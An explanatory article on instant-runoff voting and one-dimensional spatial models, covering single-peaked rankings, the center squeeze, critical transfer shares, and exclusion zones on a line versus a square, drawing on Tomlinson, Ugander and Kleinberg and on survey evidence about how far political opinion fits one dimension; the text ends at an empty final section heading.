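# Instant-runoff voting and the one-dimensional spatial model: what changes when parties do not fit on a single axis

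## What the count needs and what the spatial model adds

In instant-runoff voting (IRV), voters elect one candidate by ranking the candidates in order of preference. Officials count the first preferences, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it, and repeat the count until someone has a majority. Australians call the method preferential voting, the British call it the alternative vote, and Americans mostly call it ranked-choice voting. Australia and Ireland have used it since the early twentieth century, as Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg note in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023), and Maine, Alaska and several American cities have adopted it more recently.

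People who want to predict an IRV result, or to argue about whom the method favors, usually start by placing parties and voters on a single line from left to right. They assume that when a party is eliminated, its votes go to the next party along the line. This model is often a decent approximation, but it isn't part of IRV, and the count works the same way even when the model is wrong about an election.

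### The count

The Parliamentary Education Office's *Preferential voting example*, an official Australian explainer, has 100 voters and four candidates. Maria starts with 39 votes, Ari with 35, Joe with 20 and Lauren with 6. Nobody has the 51 votes needed to win, so Lauren is eliminated and her six ballots move to their second preferences: one to Maria, four to Ari and one to Joe. The totals are now 40, 39 and 21. Joe is eliminated next, and the preferences on his 21 ballots decide whether Maria or Ari wins.

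Each such movement of ballots is a transfer. Voters determine the transfers by ranking the candidates, and a candidate can only recommend a ranking. Muller makes this point in *Preferences in Australian federal elections*, a guide from Australia's Parliamentary Library, because journalists often say that a losing candidate "gave" the winner these votes. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Preferential voting* likewise describes votes as moving "according to the preferences marked by voters".

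Rules differ on how many candidates a voter must rank. In elections to Australia's House of Representatives, voters must number every candidate for their ballot to be valid. Elsewhere, voters may rank only some of the candidates, which is called truncating the ballot. A truncated ballot becomes exhausted, meaning it leaves the count, once all the candidates ranked on it have been eliminated. The winner may then have a majority of the ballots still in the count but fewer than half of those cast.

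### What might have one dimension

The claim that IRV "reduces to one dimension" could be about the counting rule, the ballots, or the parties' strategy. People confuse these three claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

IRV's counting rule does not require parties to fit on a single axis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible collection of ballots. In IRV, the ballots contain only rankings. With n parties there are n! possible complete rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so 24 for four parties), and officials accept all of them. They don't need to know a candidate's ideology or where the candidate lives. If two electorates submit the same rankings for different reasons, the same candidate wins in both.

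Ballots can look as if they came from one line in some places and not in others, so the question has to be checked against data. Tomlinson and colleagues cite evidence that American political opinion is strikingly one-dimensional, in that a person's view on tax policy is a good guide to their view on immigration or gun control. That is some reason to expect American ballots to fit one line, but the evidence is about opinions on issues, and a ranking of candidates also reflects who they are and what they have done. The line also doesn't have to run from left to right. A long dispute over Fiji centered on a model that ordered four parties along an ethnic axis.

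Even if every ballot fits one line, it does not follow that parties will move along it strategically, for instance toward the middle to collect transfers. Tomlinson and colleagues explicitly leave such strategy out. They derive properties of the winner from positions that are fixed or drawn at random. For example, they show that there is an exclusion zone, a set of positions from which the winner must come if any candidate stands in it. This result applies to given positions and does not predict where party leaders will move.

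### Rankings that fit an axis

A spatial model gives voters and parties positions and derives preferences from the distances between them. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, define it for any bounded space with a measure of distance, such as a line or a square. The one-dimensional version makes two assumptions, and many results depend only on the weaker one.

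The weaker assumption concerns only the order of the parties. An axis is a single ordering of the parties that all voters share. A ranking is single-peaked on that axis if support only falls as one moves away from the voter's favorite in either direction. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of tax rates, where it would be odd for a politician whose favorite rate is 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third. A ballot that is not single-peaked is an off-axis ballot.

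Elkind and colleagues say a ranking has a valley if, for some three parties in axis order, the voter puts the middle one below both of the others. They prove that a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley, and it is enough to check each set of three neighbouring parties. An equivalent condition for being single-peaked is that the voter's top two, top three and so on always form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

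Any single ballot is single-peaked on 2^(n−1) axes. The definition restricts an electorate because it requires all the voters to share one axis.

Once the axis is fixed, the number of rankings that fit it is also 2^(n−1). This can be shown by filling in a ballot from the bottom. Last place must go to one of the two parties at the ends of the axis, since any other choice would create a valley. With that party removed, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what is left. There are two options at each of n − 1 steps, and the one remaining party takes first place. So an axis allows 4 of the 6 rankings of three parties, 8 of the 24 rankings of four, and 16 of the 120 rankings of five. The allowed fraction shrinks fast, so with many parties single-peakedness is a strong assumption about a whole electorate. *Partial single peakedness*, by Feld and Grofman, describes it as a condition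 that practically no political situation meets in full.

The same argument gives a test for a set of ballots. If voters have put three different parties in last place, no axis fits, because an axis has only two ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates IRV with such a case. Of 19 voters, 7 rank the candidates A-B-C-D, 5 rank them B-C-D-A, 4 rank them D-B-C-A and 3 rank them C-D-A-B. D, A and B each come last on some ballots, so no left-to-right ordering fits. Each of the four candidates would also lose a two-way contest to at least one of the others. IRV still produces a winner. C drops out and D gains 3 votes, then B drops out and D gains 5 more, and D wins with 12 of the 19.

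The stronger assumption, the nearest-party rule, is that voters rank parties by distance from their own position, so a transferred vote always goes to the nearest remaining party. Under this rule the spacing of the parties matters as well as their order, and some single-peaked rankings become impossible. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) explains how many rankings are possible by imagining a voter who walks along the line from left to right. At the far left the voter ranks the parties in axis order. The ranking changes only when the voter passes the midpoint between two parties, and then those two swap places. With n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with a midpoint, so there are n(n − 1)/2 + 1 possible rankings, or fewer if some midpoints coincide.

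| Parties | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Possible under the nearest-party rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 |

With three parties, single-peakedness and the spatial model permit the same rankings. With four, the spatial model permits one fewer in any given electorate. Suppose the parties are ordered A, B, C, D from left to right, and consider a B supporter who ranks them B-C-D-A and a C supporter who ranks them C-B-A-D. Both rankings are single-peaked. In the spatial model, the B supporter must be to the right of the midpoint between A and D and to the left of the midpoint between B and C. The C supporter must be to the left of the A–D midpoint and to the right of the B–C midpoint. These conditions require the midpoints to be in opposite orders, so one electorate cannot contain both voters. If the gap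 between A and B is wider than the gap between C and D, only the B supporter can exist.

Counting distinct rankings isn't a sufficient check, either. Elkind and colleagues construct three ballots over six candidates that are single-peaked on a common axis, but no placement of voters and candidates on a line produces them, because the distances they require can't all hold at once.

### Where the votes of an eliminated party go

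The axis helps predict an IRV count mainly by implying how votes will transfer, and these implications are quite different for parties at the ends and parties in between.

If a voter's favorite is the leftmost party, the axis determines the entire ranking, because support must fall with each step to the right. When that party is eliminated, all its votes go to the nearest remaining party. Supporters of a party in the middle may rank either neighbor second. Of the eight single-peaked rankings of A, B, C and D, one begins with A, three with B, three with C and one with D. Of the three that begin with B, one has A second and two have C second. The axis allows B's votes to divide between A and C in any proportion, but none can go to D while C is still in the count.

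When a party is removed, single-peaked ballots are still single-peaked on the axis of remaining parties, so the same reasoning applies in each round.

Together with a map of where voters stand, the nearest-party rule also determines how an eliminated candidate's supporters divide. In one example from Tomlinson and colleagues, candidates A, B, C and D stand at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 on a line from 0 to 1. If voters are spread evenly, A gets 25% of first preferences, B 10%, C 27.5% and D 37.5%. B drops out. The midpoint between A and C is 0.3, where B stands, so B's supporters divide equally, giving A 30% and C 32.5%. A is now last and drops out. Because A is the leftmost candidate, all of its 30% goes to C, who beats D by 62.5% to 37.5%. If voters are instead bunched toward the two extremes, A wins from the same four positions. An analyst who accepts the line, the rule and the candidates'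 exact positions therefore still needs to know where the voters are to work out the winner.

### Black's theorem and the squeezed center

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way contest. Many elections have none, since A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that there is always a Condorcet winner when an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings on a shared axis, and that it is the median voter's favorite. This is the median voter theorem, the best-known result about single-peaked ballots.

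To prove this, we line the voters up by the position of their favorite party and call the middle voter's favorite M. The middle voter prefers M to any party on M's left, and so does everyone further right, because M is either their favorite or lies between their favorite and the other party. Together these voters are more than half the electorate. The same argument in reverse covers parties to M's right. With an even number of voters, the favorites of the two middle voters can tie. The proof uses only order, so it does not need the nearest-party rule.

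Black developed his theorem with committees in mind. Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the article, that Black's natural examples were numerical quantities such as the school-leaving age, and asks how well the theorem carries over to candidates. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that its conclusion does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. They prove a substitute that holds under further conditions on the electorate, but it guarantees that the mean voter's favorite survives only if a challenger needs a 64% majority to win.

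The procedure Black had in mind was a search for the motion that can defeat every other. IRV works differently, and it can eliminate the Condorcet winner even when every ballot fits the axis perfectly.

Suppose that among 100 voters, Left has 35 first preferences, Center 30 and Right 35. All the Left and Right voters rank Center second, as they must on a single axis. Of the Center voters, 18 rank Left second and 12 rank Right second. Center is eliminated first, and Left then beats Right by 53 to 47. But Center would have beaten either party head to head by 65 to 35. Theorists call this a center squeeze, in which a middle candidate is the Condorcet winner but is eliminated early because it has few first preferences. The Center for Election Science, which promotes the rival method of approval voting, makes its case with a very similar example, with first preferences of 35, 33 and 32.

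If 16 of the 35 Right voters instead rank Left second and Center last, the IRV count is identical in every round, because Right survives to the final round and the second preferences on its ballots are never used. But Left now beats Center 51 to 49 in a two-way contest. Left still beats Right, so it is now the Condorcet winner, and the count that looked like a squeeze elects the candidate whom majorities prefer. The three parties also no longer fit on a single axis in any order, because each party is ranked last by some voters.

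The published totals are not enough to tell these two elections apart. Real elections can have the same gap. Muller observes that in 136 divisions at Australia's 2019 federal election, the final two candidates came from Labor and the Liberal/National Coalition, and that the Electoral Commission does not count the later preferences of either candidate's voters in such contests. For most of the country, then, the official figures do not show how supporters of the two largest parties ranked everyone else. An analyst who declares a center squeeze from figures like these has to assume those rankings, usually by placing the parties on a single axis.

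How much this matters depends on the vote shares. In the example, it took nearly half of Right's supporters to overturn Center's claim. In *Voters' Preference*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Farquharson (1966) imagined a British constituency with Labour on 49%, the Conservatives on 43% and the Liberals on 8%. He thought it reasonable to treat British politics as single-peaked and to suppose that Liberals' second preferences split evenly between the other two parties. The Liberal is then the Condorcet winner with only 8% of first preferences, beating the Conservative 57 to 43 and Labour 51 to 49. IRV would eliminate the Liberal first and elect Labour, 53 to 47. But if just 2 of the 43 points of Conservative support preferred Labour to the Liberal, Labour would beat the Liberal 51 to 49 and be the Condorcet winner instead. Whether IRV elects the Condorcet winner here therefore depends on the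 second preferences of fewer than one Conservative in twenty.

### The critical transfer share

Off-axis ballots can change the IRV result when they belong to a party that is eliminated. Suppose Left has 40 votes, Center 35 and Right 25. Right is last and sits at the end of the axis, so the one-dimensional model predicts that all 25 of its votes go to Center, who wins 60 to 40. But some Right voters may prefer Left to Center, perhaps because they dislike Center's leader or because the two outer parties agree on something that the axis leaves out. Center needs more than 15 of the 25 Right votes (60%) to win. If nine Right voters prefer Left, Center still wins 51 to 49. If ten do, the result is a tie, and if eleven do, Left wins.

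That 60% is the critical transfer share, the share of an eliminated party's votes that a trailing finalist needs in order to win. For the general case, let the leading finalist have L votes and the trailing finalist T, with E votes in the pile about to move. (In a longer count the pile includes whatever the eliminated party has inherited from earlier rounds.) A share p of the pile goes to the trailing finalist and a share q to the leader, and the rest is exhausted. The trailing finalist wins if

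T + pE > L + qE, which rearranges to **p − q > (L − T)/E**.

In words, the net share of the pile must exceed the lead divided by the size of the pile. When every ballot ranks both finalists, q is 1 − p and the condition becomes p > ½ + (L − T)/(2E). For Left and Center, the threshold is ½ + 5/50, the 60% found above. For Maria and Ari, with a lead of 1 and a pile of 21, the threshold is a little over 52%, so Ari needs 12 of Joe's 21 votes. If the lead is larger than the pile, the trailing candidate cannot win.

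The formula lets us measure how much an axis-based forecast depends on the axis. If the eliminated party is at one end and its supporters all rank every party in axis order, p is 1 and q is 0, so the neighboring party wins whenever the pile is bigger than the lead. The further the critical share is below 100%, the safer that forecast is. If the eliminated party is in the middle, with a finalist on each side, the axis alone doesn't determine p, so a forecast needs another source for it, such as a survey or an assumption about where the voters stand.

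Exhausted ballots reduce the number of transfers Center needs but raise the share it needs of the ballots that transfer. If a fifth of Right's 25 voters rank nobody else, Center needs just over 50% of Right's original votes instead of just over 60%, but more than 62.5% of the 20 ballots that still transfer. The forecast of a 60–40 win for Center can therefore fail even if no Right voter prefers Left to Center. Each Right voter who ranks Left next cuts Center's margin by two votes, and each who ranks nobody else cuts it by one, so ten voters of the first kind or twenty of the second would erase the 20-vote margin.

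## Candidates on a line: the middle two-thirds result

The strongest argument for analyzing IRV on a line is a theorem that Tomlinson and colleagues proved in 2023. Suppose political positions run from 0 to 1, voters are spread evenly along the line, and every voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner also stands in that range, no matter how many candidates there are or where the others stand. The middle two-thirds of the line is therefore an exclusion zone, and an analyst who accepts the model can rule out a winner from either edge while knowing very little else about the candidates.

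### Why the last moderate survives

A candidate inside the zone is a moderate, and a candidate outside it is an extremist. IRV eliminates candidates one at a time, so unless the extremists all go first, the count reaches a point where a single moderate faces only extremists. If there are extremists on both sides, the moderate has one neighbor below 1/6 and another above 5/6, so the gap between them is more than 2/3. A candidate's support ends at the midpoint to each neighbor, so with evenly spread voters the moderate gets half of that gap, which is more than a third of the vote.

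At least two extremists share the remainder, which is less than two-thirds, so one of them has less than a third. That extremist, or one with fewer votes, drops out. The same reasoning applies in each later round until the surviving extremists are all on one side, say the right. The nearest of them is beyond 5/6 and the moderate is no further left than 1/6, so the midpoint between the two is to the right of 1/2 and the moderate has a majority.

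The proof also works for any wider interval from c to 1 − c, because the gap around the last moderate is even bigger. So if no candidate stands in the middle two-thirds, the one closest to the center wins.

The result does not hold for a narrower interval. With three candidates at c, 1/2 and 1 − c, the middle one gets half the gap between the other two, or 1/2 − c. Each outer candidate gets the c voters on the far side plus half the distance to the center, or 1/4 + c/2. When c is 1/6, all three have exactly a third. When c is larger, the middle candidate has the fewest votes and is eliminated first. With c at 0.2, the totals are 35%, 30% and 35%, the same first preferences as in the Left, Center and Right example of a center squeeze.

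### Why plurality has no comparable zone

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first preferences wins. In the earlier example with evenly spread voters and candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, plurality elects the candidate at 0.85 with 37.5% of first preferences, even though that position is just outside the zone and the other three candidates are moderates. IRV elects the candidate at 0.4.

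In a simpler example, candidates at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 receive 45%, 40% and 15% of first preferences. Plurality elects the candidate at 0.1 because the other two split the voters on the right. IRV transfers the 15% to the candidate at 0.8, who wins 55% to 45%.

Tomlinson and colleagues show that such crowding can make almost any candidate the plurality winner. A candidate who is not at the very end of the line can win if there is a gap on each side and rivals are packed closely along the rest of the line. Each rival then gets a small share of the vote, while the chosen candidate gets the voters in the nearer half of each gap. This works for any continuous voter distribution with some voters everywhere on the line. In a plain-language account of the result, they note that plurality can elect a far-right candidate even when 99% of voters are on the far left.

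The smallest exclusion zone gives a rough measure of how strongly a method favors the center. In their 2025 sequel, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that each method has exactly one smallest zone in a given setting. When voters are spread evenly along a line, the smallest zone is the single point 1/2 for any method that always elects a Condorcet winner, the middle two-thirds for IRV, and everything except the two endpoints for plurality.

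If candidates take random positions, the difference between IRV and plurality grows with the number of candidates. An extremist can win under IRV only if all k candidates are extremists, which has probability (1/3)^k, or about 4% for three candidates and 0.4% for five. Under plurality, the winner's position becomes equally likely to be anywhere on the line as the number of candidates grows. Tomlinson and colleagues prove this by joining the ends of the line to form a circle, where all positions are equivalent. Cutting the circle open again affects only the two candidates beside the cut, and with many candidates, those two almost never win.

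### Uneven and polarized electorates

Real voters are not evenly spread, but a version of the theorem holds for many distributions that are symmetric about the center. Let F(x) be the share of voters to the left of x. The last moderate, at position x, does worst when the nearest extremists stand just outside c and 1 − c. The moderate then receives the voters between the two midpoints, and the interval from c to 1 − c is an exclusion zone if

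F((x + 1 − c)/2) − F((c + x)/2) > 1/3

for every x from c to 1/2.

If voters are denser toward the center, the zone can start at the point with a sixth of the voters to its left and end at the matching point on the right. With a bell-shaped electorate, the zone covers less than two-thirds of the line, so the guarantee is tighter.

If voters are denser toward the edges, the center is the hardest place for the last moderate to survive. With rivals at 0 and 1, a candidate at 1/2 gets only the voters between 1/4 and 3/4. If more than a third of voters are to the left of 1/4 and, by symmetry, more than a third are to the right of 3/4, the center candidate gets less than a third and is eliminated first. The protection therefore depends on F(1/4), the share of voters to the left of 1/4, being less than 1/3. When this holds, the zone starts at 2(m − 1/4), where m is the point with exactly a third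 of the voters to its left.

For example, suppose each outer quarter of the line holds 30% of the voters and each inner quarter holds 20%. Then m is about 0.292 and the zone runs from 1/12 to 11/12. At the limit, the zone covers the whole line, so it excludes no candidates.

When polarization passes the limit, the result reverses. If at least one candidate stands between 0 and 2m and at least one in the matching stretch on the right, the winner must come from one of those two stretches. With 36% of voters in each outer quarter and 14% in each inner quarter, 2m is about 0.463. No candidate in the central 7% of the line can then win, however many run there. This excluded strip is narrow just past the limit and widens as more voters move outward.

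Tomlinson and colleagues think modern democracies are probably not this polarized, and point out that more than a third of Americans call themselves moderate. That is weak evidence, because the label doesn't show where someone is on the line. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) repeats an objection by the political scientist David Broockman, that a single scale doesn't distinguish moderates from people whose extreme views point in different directions. Someone who wants both very high taxes and a ban on abortion may average out at the center without liking centrist candidates. If many self-described moderates are like this, a center candidate has fewer supporters than the label suggests.

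High polarization is also the main danger in the simulations in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026). It can substantially raise the chance that IRV elects a weak candidate, usually through a center squeeze.

These results all assume that voters are distributed symmetrically and rank every candidate. Tomlinson and colleagues expect exclusion zones to exist for asymmetric distributions too, though in a less tidy form. They leave open whether the effect weakens when voters rank only some of the candidates.

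### The median candidate can still lose

The theorem rules out a winner from the edges when a moderate runs, but it doesn't determine which moderate wins, and the winner can be far from the median voter. Suppose voters are evenly spread and the candidates are at 0.175, 0.5 and 0.83, all inside the middle two-thirds. They receive 33.75%, 32.75% and 33.5% of first preferences. The median candidate is eliminated, and the candidate at 0.175 wins the final round with 50.25%, despite being someone the median candidate would have beaten head-to-head by about 66 to 34. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) notes that in three-candidate contests on a line, the central candidate often has the fewest first preferences even when closest to the median voter.

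IRV's supporters can reply that plurality would not have elected the median candidate here either. More generally, Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, proved that with single-peaked ballots and at most four candidates, IRV elects the median voter's favorite whenever plurality does. The proof uses only the candidates' order on the line, so the result holds for unevenly distributed voters and any spacing between candidates.

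With three or four candidates and single-peaked ballots, the median voter's favorite, M, wins if M also leads on first preferences. If M is at an end of the axis, M already has a majority. Otherwise, at least one side of M has only one candidate, P. No votes can transfer to P while M is still in the count, because M stands between P and everyone else. So M stays ahead of P and can't be last. If P is eliminated, all of P's votes go to M, who then has the votes of the median voter and everyone on P's side, which is a majority.

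With five candidates, M can have two rivals on each side, and one rival can inherit the other's votes. Grofman and Feld place candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91 on a line from 0 to 100. If voters are spread evenly, the first preferences are 19%, 20.5%, 21%, 20.5% and 19%, so the median candidate wins under plurality. Under IRV, the two outermost candidates are eliminated first, and their votes transfer to the candidates at 29 and 71, who rise to 39.5% each. The median candidate still has 21% and is eliminated next.

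Tomlinson and colleagues strengthen the four-candidate result for symmetric electorates that follow the nearest-party rule. With up to four candidates, the IRV winner is never further from the center than the plurality winner, even when plurality doesn't elect the median candidate. This result can again fail with five candidates.

Grofman and Feld cite simulations by Anthony McGann in which IRV generally elects the Condorcet winner more often than plurality, almost regardless of where the voters are, so such counterexamples don't mean that plurality is better for median candidates in large fields. They also report a reanalysis of five American Psychological Association elections. Filling in incomplete rankings by two methods produced ten contests, all with a Condorcet winner. IRV failed to elect that candidate twice, and plurality failed five times. The sample is small, and Grofman and Feld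 could only conjecture that the ballots roughly fitted an axis.

Grofman and Feld recommend that reformers consider the Coombs rule, which removes the candidate with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. On single-peaked ballots, it always elects the Condorcet winner, who is the median voter's favorite. If this candidate has rivals on both sides, no voter ranks the candidate last. If all the rivals are on one side, a majority of voters rank the furthest rival last. Since the voters and the axis are the same under both rules, the center squeeze comes from IRV's use of first preferences. But Grofman and Feld warn that the guarantee for Coombs also fails in two dimensions.

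### Do political opinions fit one line?

These theorems are useful for forecasting only if voters rank candidates roughly by how close they are on a single line. Tomlinson and colleagues defend that assumption with research showing that Americans' views on one issue predict their views on others, but some of the work they cite is about members of Congress rather than voters.

Early survey evidence gave little support for placing voters on a single line. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that correlations between people's positions on pairs of issues were rarely above 0.3. *Constrained Citizens?* (Hare 2021) finds that voters' positions have since become more closely linked. Hare used answers on fifteen issues from 24,059 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, between 1980 and 2016. He used a statistical model to estimate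 how closely each issue was tied to one underlying left-right dimension in each survey year. None of the fifteen became less closely tied. Abortion had almost no connection to the dimension in the 1980s, but by 2016 it was tied about as closely as defense spending. The trend included people who pay little attention to politics, although they still fit the dimension less well than others.

Two other analyses of the same survey series agree. In *Peak Polarization?*, Abramowitz finds that one liberal-conservative dimension largely explains Americans' policy preferences in 2020. *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) finds that attitudes across eight topics became more aligned between 2004 and 2020.

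Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, used surveys from 1972 to 2004 and reached a different conclusion. Americans' issue positions increasingly matched their party, but there was little evidence that the positions increasingly matched each other. Part of the disagreement is due to timing, since much of the change that Hare finds on health insurance came between 2008 and 2012, and the change on immigration came between 2012 and 2016. Method also contributed, because Baldassarri and Gelman correlated pairs of issues, and random error in answers to single questions makes such correlations look weaker than they are.

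More recent evidence against a single line is harder to explain by its date. Pattison (2025), in *Public Ideological Polarization*, separates two ways a public can polarize: people may disagree more in general, or their disagreements may increasingly fall along one dimension. In the General Social Survey, another long-running American study, the increase since the 1990s came mostly from general disagreement, with race as the main exception. However, Pattison measures each topic separately, so the finding is better evidence about opinion within a topic than about whether views on abortion predict views on tax.

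In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the correlations between liberal and conservative positions across issues are all positive, yet a second dimension accounts for almost as much variation as the first. Each participant was asked about only four issues, so the estimate of the second dimension is rough. The wording of questions may also make the public look more one-dimensional than it is. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), people who called themselves conservative in general also called themselves conservative on global trade and corporate regulation. But when asked about actual policies in those areas, respondents across the spectrum broadly agreed with the liberal position.

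American opinion has a strong left-right tendency that has probably grown, but a single line still leaves out a good deal. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys from 155 countries and scored respondents on several dimensions. In the United States, the correlation between social and economic positions is 0.54. If both scores follow a bell curve, about a third of Americans are to the left of the median on one dimension and to the right of it on the other.

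The United States is also the most favorable case for the one-dimensional model, with the highest correlation of the 96 countries that Ibrahim and colleagues could test. The median country is at 0.01, and Australia, which has used IRV for a century, is at 0.27. *Unfolding GAL-TAN*, a study of Western European opinion, likewise describes the link between economic and cultural attitudes as quite weak and finds that it takes more than two dimensions to describe voters' opinions. An argument for the one-dimensional model based on American opinion therefore needs checking before it is applied to other countries.

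Even if every issue lined up perfectly on one axis, ballots might not be single-peaked. Grofman and Feld, who consider single-peakedness realistic in most elections, give the example of American hawks late in the Vietnam War. Some wanted all-out war first, immediate withdrawal second, and the existing limited war last. The three policies have an obvious order, but this ranking is not single-peaked because it puts the middle policy last.

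Ballots can be single-peaked even when voters' opinions are weakly correlated, because the candidates' positions matter too. Suppose voters' economic and social views are unrelated, but all the candidates stand on one straight line through the two-dimensional space. A voter's distance from that line adds the same amount to the squared distance to every candidate, so it can't change the voter's ranking. Every ballot is then single-peaked along that line. This may be a better defense of the model in the United States than one based on public opinion, since Hare notes that legislators, party activists and campaign donors there all take positions that fit a left-right line. But it requires every serious candidate to be on the line. When voters are spread evenly over a square and candidates can stand anywhere in it, IRV has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole square.

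## Voters on a square: what a second dimension removes

In their 2025 paper, Tomlinson and colleagues settled a question left open by their work on the line. They proved that if voters are spread evenly over a square or any other rectangle, or over a box with three or more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole space. However small the region an analyst wants to rule out, a candidate inside it can win some election in which a candidate from outside it also runs. The proof covers both straight-line distance and city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences on each dimension.

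### Surrounding the center

A candidate on a line has at most two neighbors. On a square, rivals can close in from more directions. Take a square with sides of length 1 and put one candidate at the center and four others at distance d from it, to the left, to the right, above and below. The boundary between the center candidate and each rival is halfway between them, so the center's supporters fill a smaller square with sides of length d. The center gets d² of the vote and each rival gets (1 − d²)/4. The center therefore has the fewest votes when

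d² < (1 − d²)/4, which means **d < 1/√5, or about 0.447**.

At d = 0.4, the center candidate gets 16% of first-choice votes and each of the four rivals gets 21%. The center candidate is eliminated first, although it would beat any one of the rivals head-to-head by 70 to 30.

On the line, two rivals at equal distances from the center candidate can eliminate it only if they are less than 1/3 away. Rivals at 0.1 and 0.9 are too far away, so the center candidate gets 40% to their 30% each and goes on to win. It also wins on the square if only the left and right rivals run, because its supporters then fill a vertical strip that holds 40% of the voters. Adding the top and bottom rivals cuts off the ends of the strip and reduces the center candidate's share to 16%.

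In three dimensions the center is weaker still, because six rivals can surround it, leaving it with d³ of the vote and each of them with (1 − d³)/6. Even if the rivals stand on the faces of the cube, as far away as possible in those directions, the center gets 12.5% and each rival about 14.6%. A candidate who is moderate on all three issues then loses to six candidates who are each as extreme as possible on one issue and perfectly moderate on the other two.

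### The Condorcet Chain Lemma

The five-candidate example shows that neither the center alone nor the central square from 1/6 to 5/6 on both dimensions is an exclusion zone, since all four rivals stand outside that square. The example does not rule out larger regions, such as everything except the corners. Tomlinson and colleagues rule out every region at once by linking several elections in an argument they call the Condorcet Chain Lemma.

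The argument relies on the fact that the candidate nearer the center of the square always wins a two-way contest. Under straight-line distance, a straight line separates the two candidates' supporters. Any line through the center divides the voters in half, so if the separating line misses the center, the side containing the center, which belongs to the nearer candidate, has a majority. The center therefore beats every other position, and a corner can at best tie with another corner.

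Now suppose that some set of positions, S, is an exclusion zone.

1. S must contain the center. If a candidate from S faces a candidate at the center, the center wins, and the winner has to come from S.
2. If a member of S runs in an election and a candidate at position w can win it, S must contain w. This follows directly from the definition of a zone.
3. Find an election in which the center runs but someone else can win. By step 2, that winner is in S. Then find an election in which this new member of S runs but someone else can win, and continue until the possible winner is a corner.
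4. Every other position beats or ties with a corner in a two-way contest, so by step 2 every position is in S. The zone is the whole square.

For the square, four elections are enough. The positions below satisfy the conditions in the proof, with the center at (0.5, 0.5).

| Election | First candidate out | Rivals | Possible winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) with 16% | Four at distance 0.4, with 21% each | (0.5, 0.1) |
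| 2 | (0.5, 0.1) with 30% | (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), with 35% each | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) with 32% | (0, 0.18) and (0, 0.82), with 34% each | (0, 0.82) |
| 4 | (0, 0.82) with 31.7% | (0, 0) with 32.6% and (1, 1) with 35.7% | (0, 0) |

Any boundary drawn between the center and the corners fails in at least one of the four elections in the chain, although a corner candidate never wins an election in which a center candidate runs. For example, a disc of radius 0.45 around the center fails in the second election, where a candidate 0.4 from the center loses to one 0.5 away.

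Each winner in the table also needs a favorable tie-break. A win that depends on a tie-break is enough for the proof, because a zone has to hold however officials break ties. On the square, this dependence is mostly a technicality. The first candidate eliminated trails by a clear margin each time, so small shifts in the rivals' positions can break the later ties without saving that candidate. A candidate exactly at a corner can never win outright, but one just inside the corner can beat a candidate at the opposite corner.

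Ties matter more when positions are discrete. In *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting*, Birmpas, Habibi and colleagues (2026) give the example of three voters in a row with a candidate at each voter's position, so each candidate gets one vote. The middle position is an exclusion zone by itself if the tie-breaking rule always favors the middle candidate, but not if any tied candidate may be eliminated.

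### Thin rectangles and candidates in a line

None of the one-dimensional guarantee holds on a rectangle, however thin and close to a line the rectangle is.

Suppose the rectangle is 10 units long and 1 unit high. A candidate stands at the center, and two rivals stand a tiny distance to the left, one 1/6 of a unit higher and the other 1/6 lower. The center candidate gets only a narrow horizontal band of voters, about 17%, and the rivals get about 42% each. The center candidate drops out, and one of the rivals can win. That rival would then lose a two-way contest, by 58 to 42, to a candidate at mid-height directly below or above it. The winning position is at mid-height again, but slightly further left than before. Repeating these two elections moves the winning position to the left edge, and further elections take it to a corner. For rectangles of height 1, the number of elections in the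 chain grows roughly with the square of the length.

The construction works because the three candidates are almost identical on the long dimension, so even voters at the far ends choose among them on the short one. If the candidates were well spaced along the long dimension, the count would go almost exactly as it does on a line. So the theorem doesn't imply that a minor second issue usually changes who wins.

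To extend the result to boxes with more dimensions, Tomlinson and colleagues place all the candidates on a plane inside the box. As with candidates on a line, a voter's distance from the plane doesn't affect their ranking, so the election works as it would on a rectangle. They then move the winner toward a corner one dimension at a time.

The same reasoning shows a limit of the theorem. If all the candidates are on a line parallel to one side of the square, the one-dimensional theorem applies in full, and the middle two-thirds of that line is an exclusion zone. If they are all on a diagonal, more voters are level with its middle than with its ends, and the zone shrinks to about the middle 42%. Voters fill the square in both cases, and the guarantee disappears only when the candidates also spread out in two dimensions.

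### How many rankings a second dimension allows

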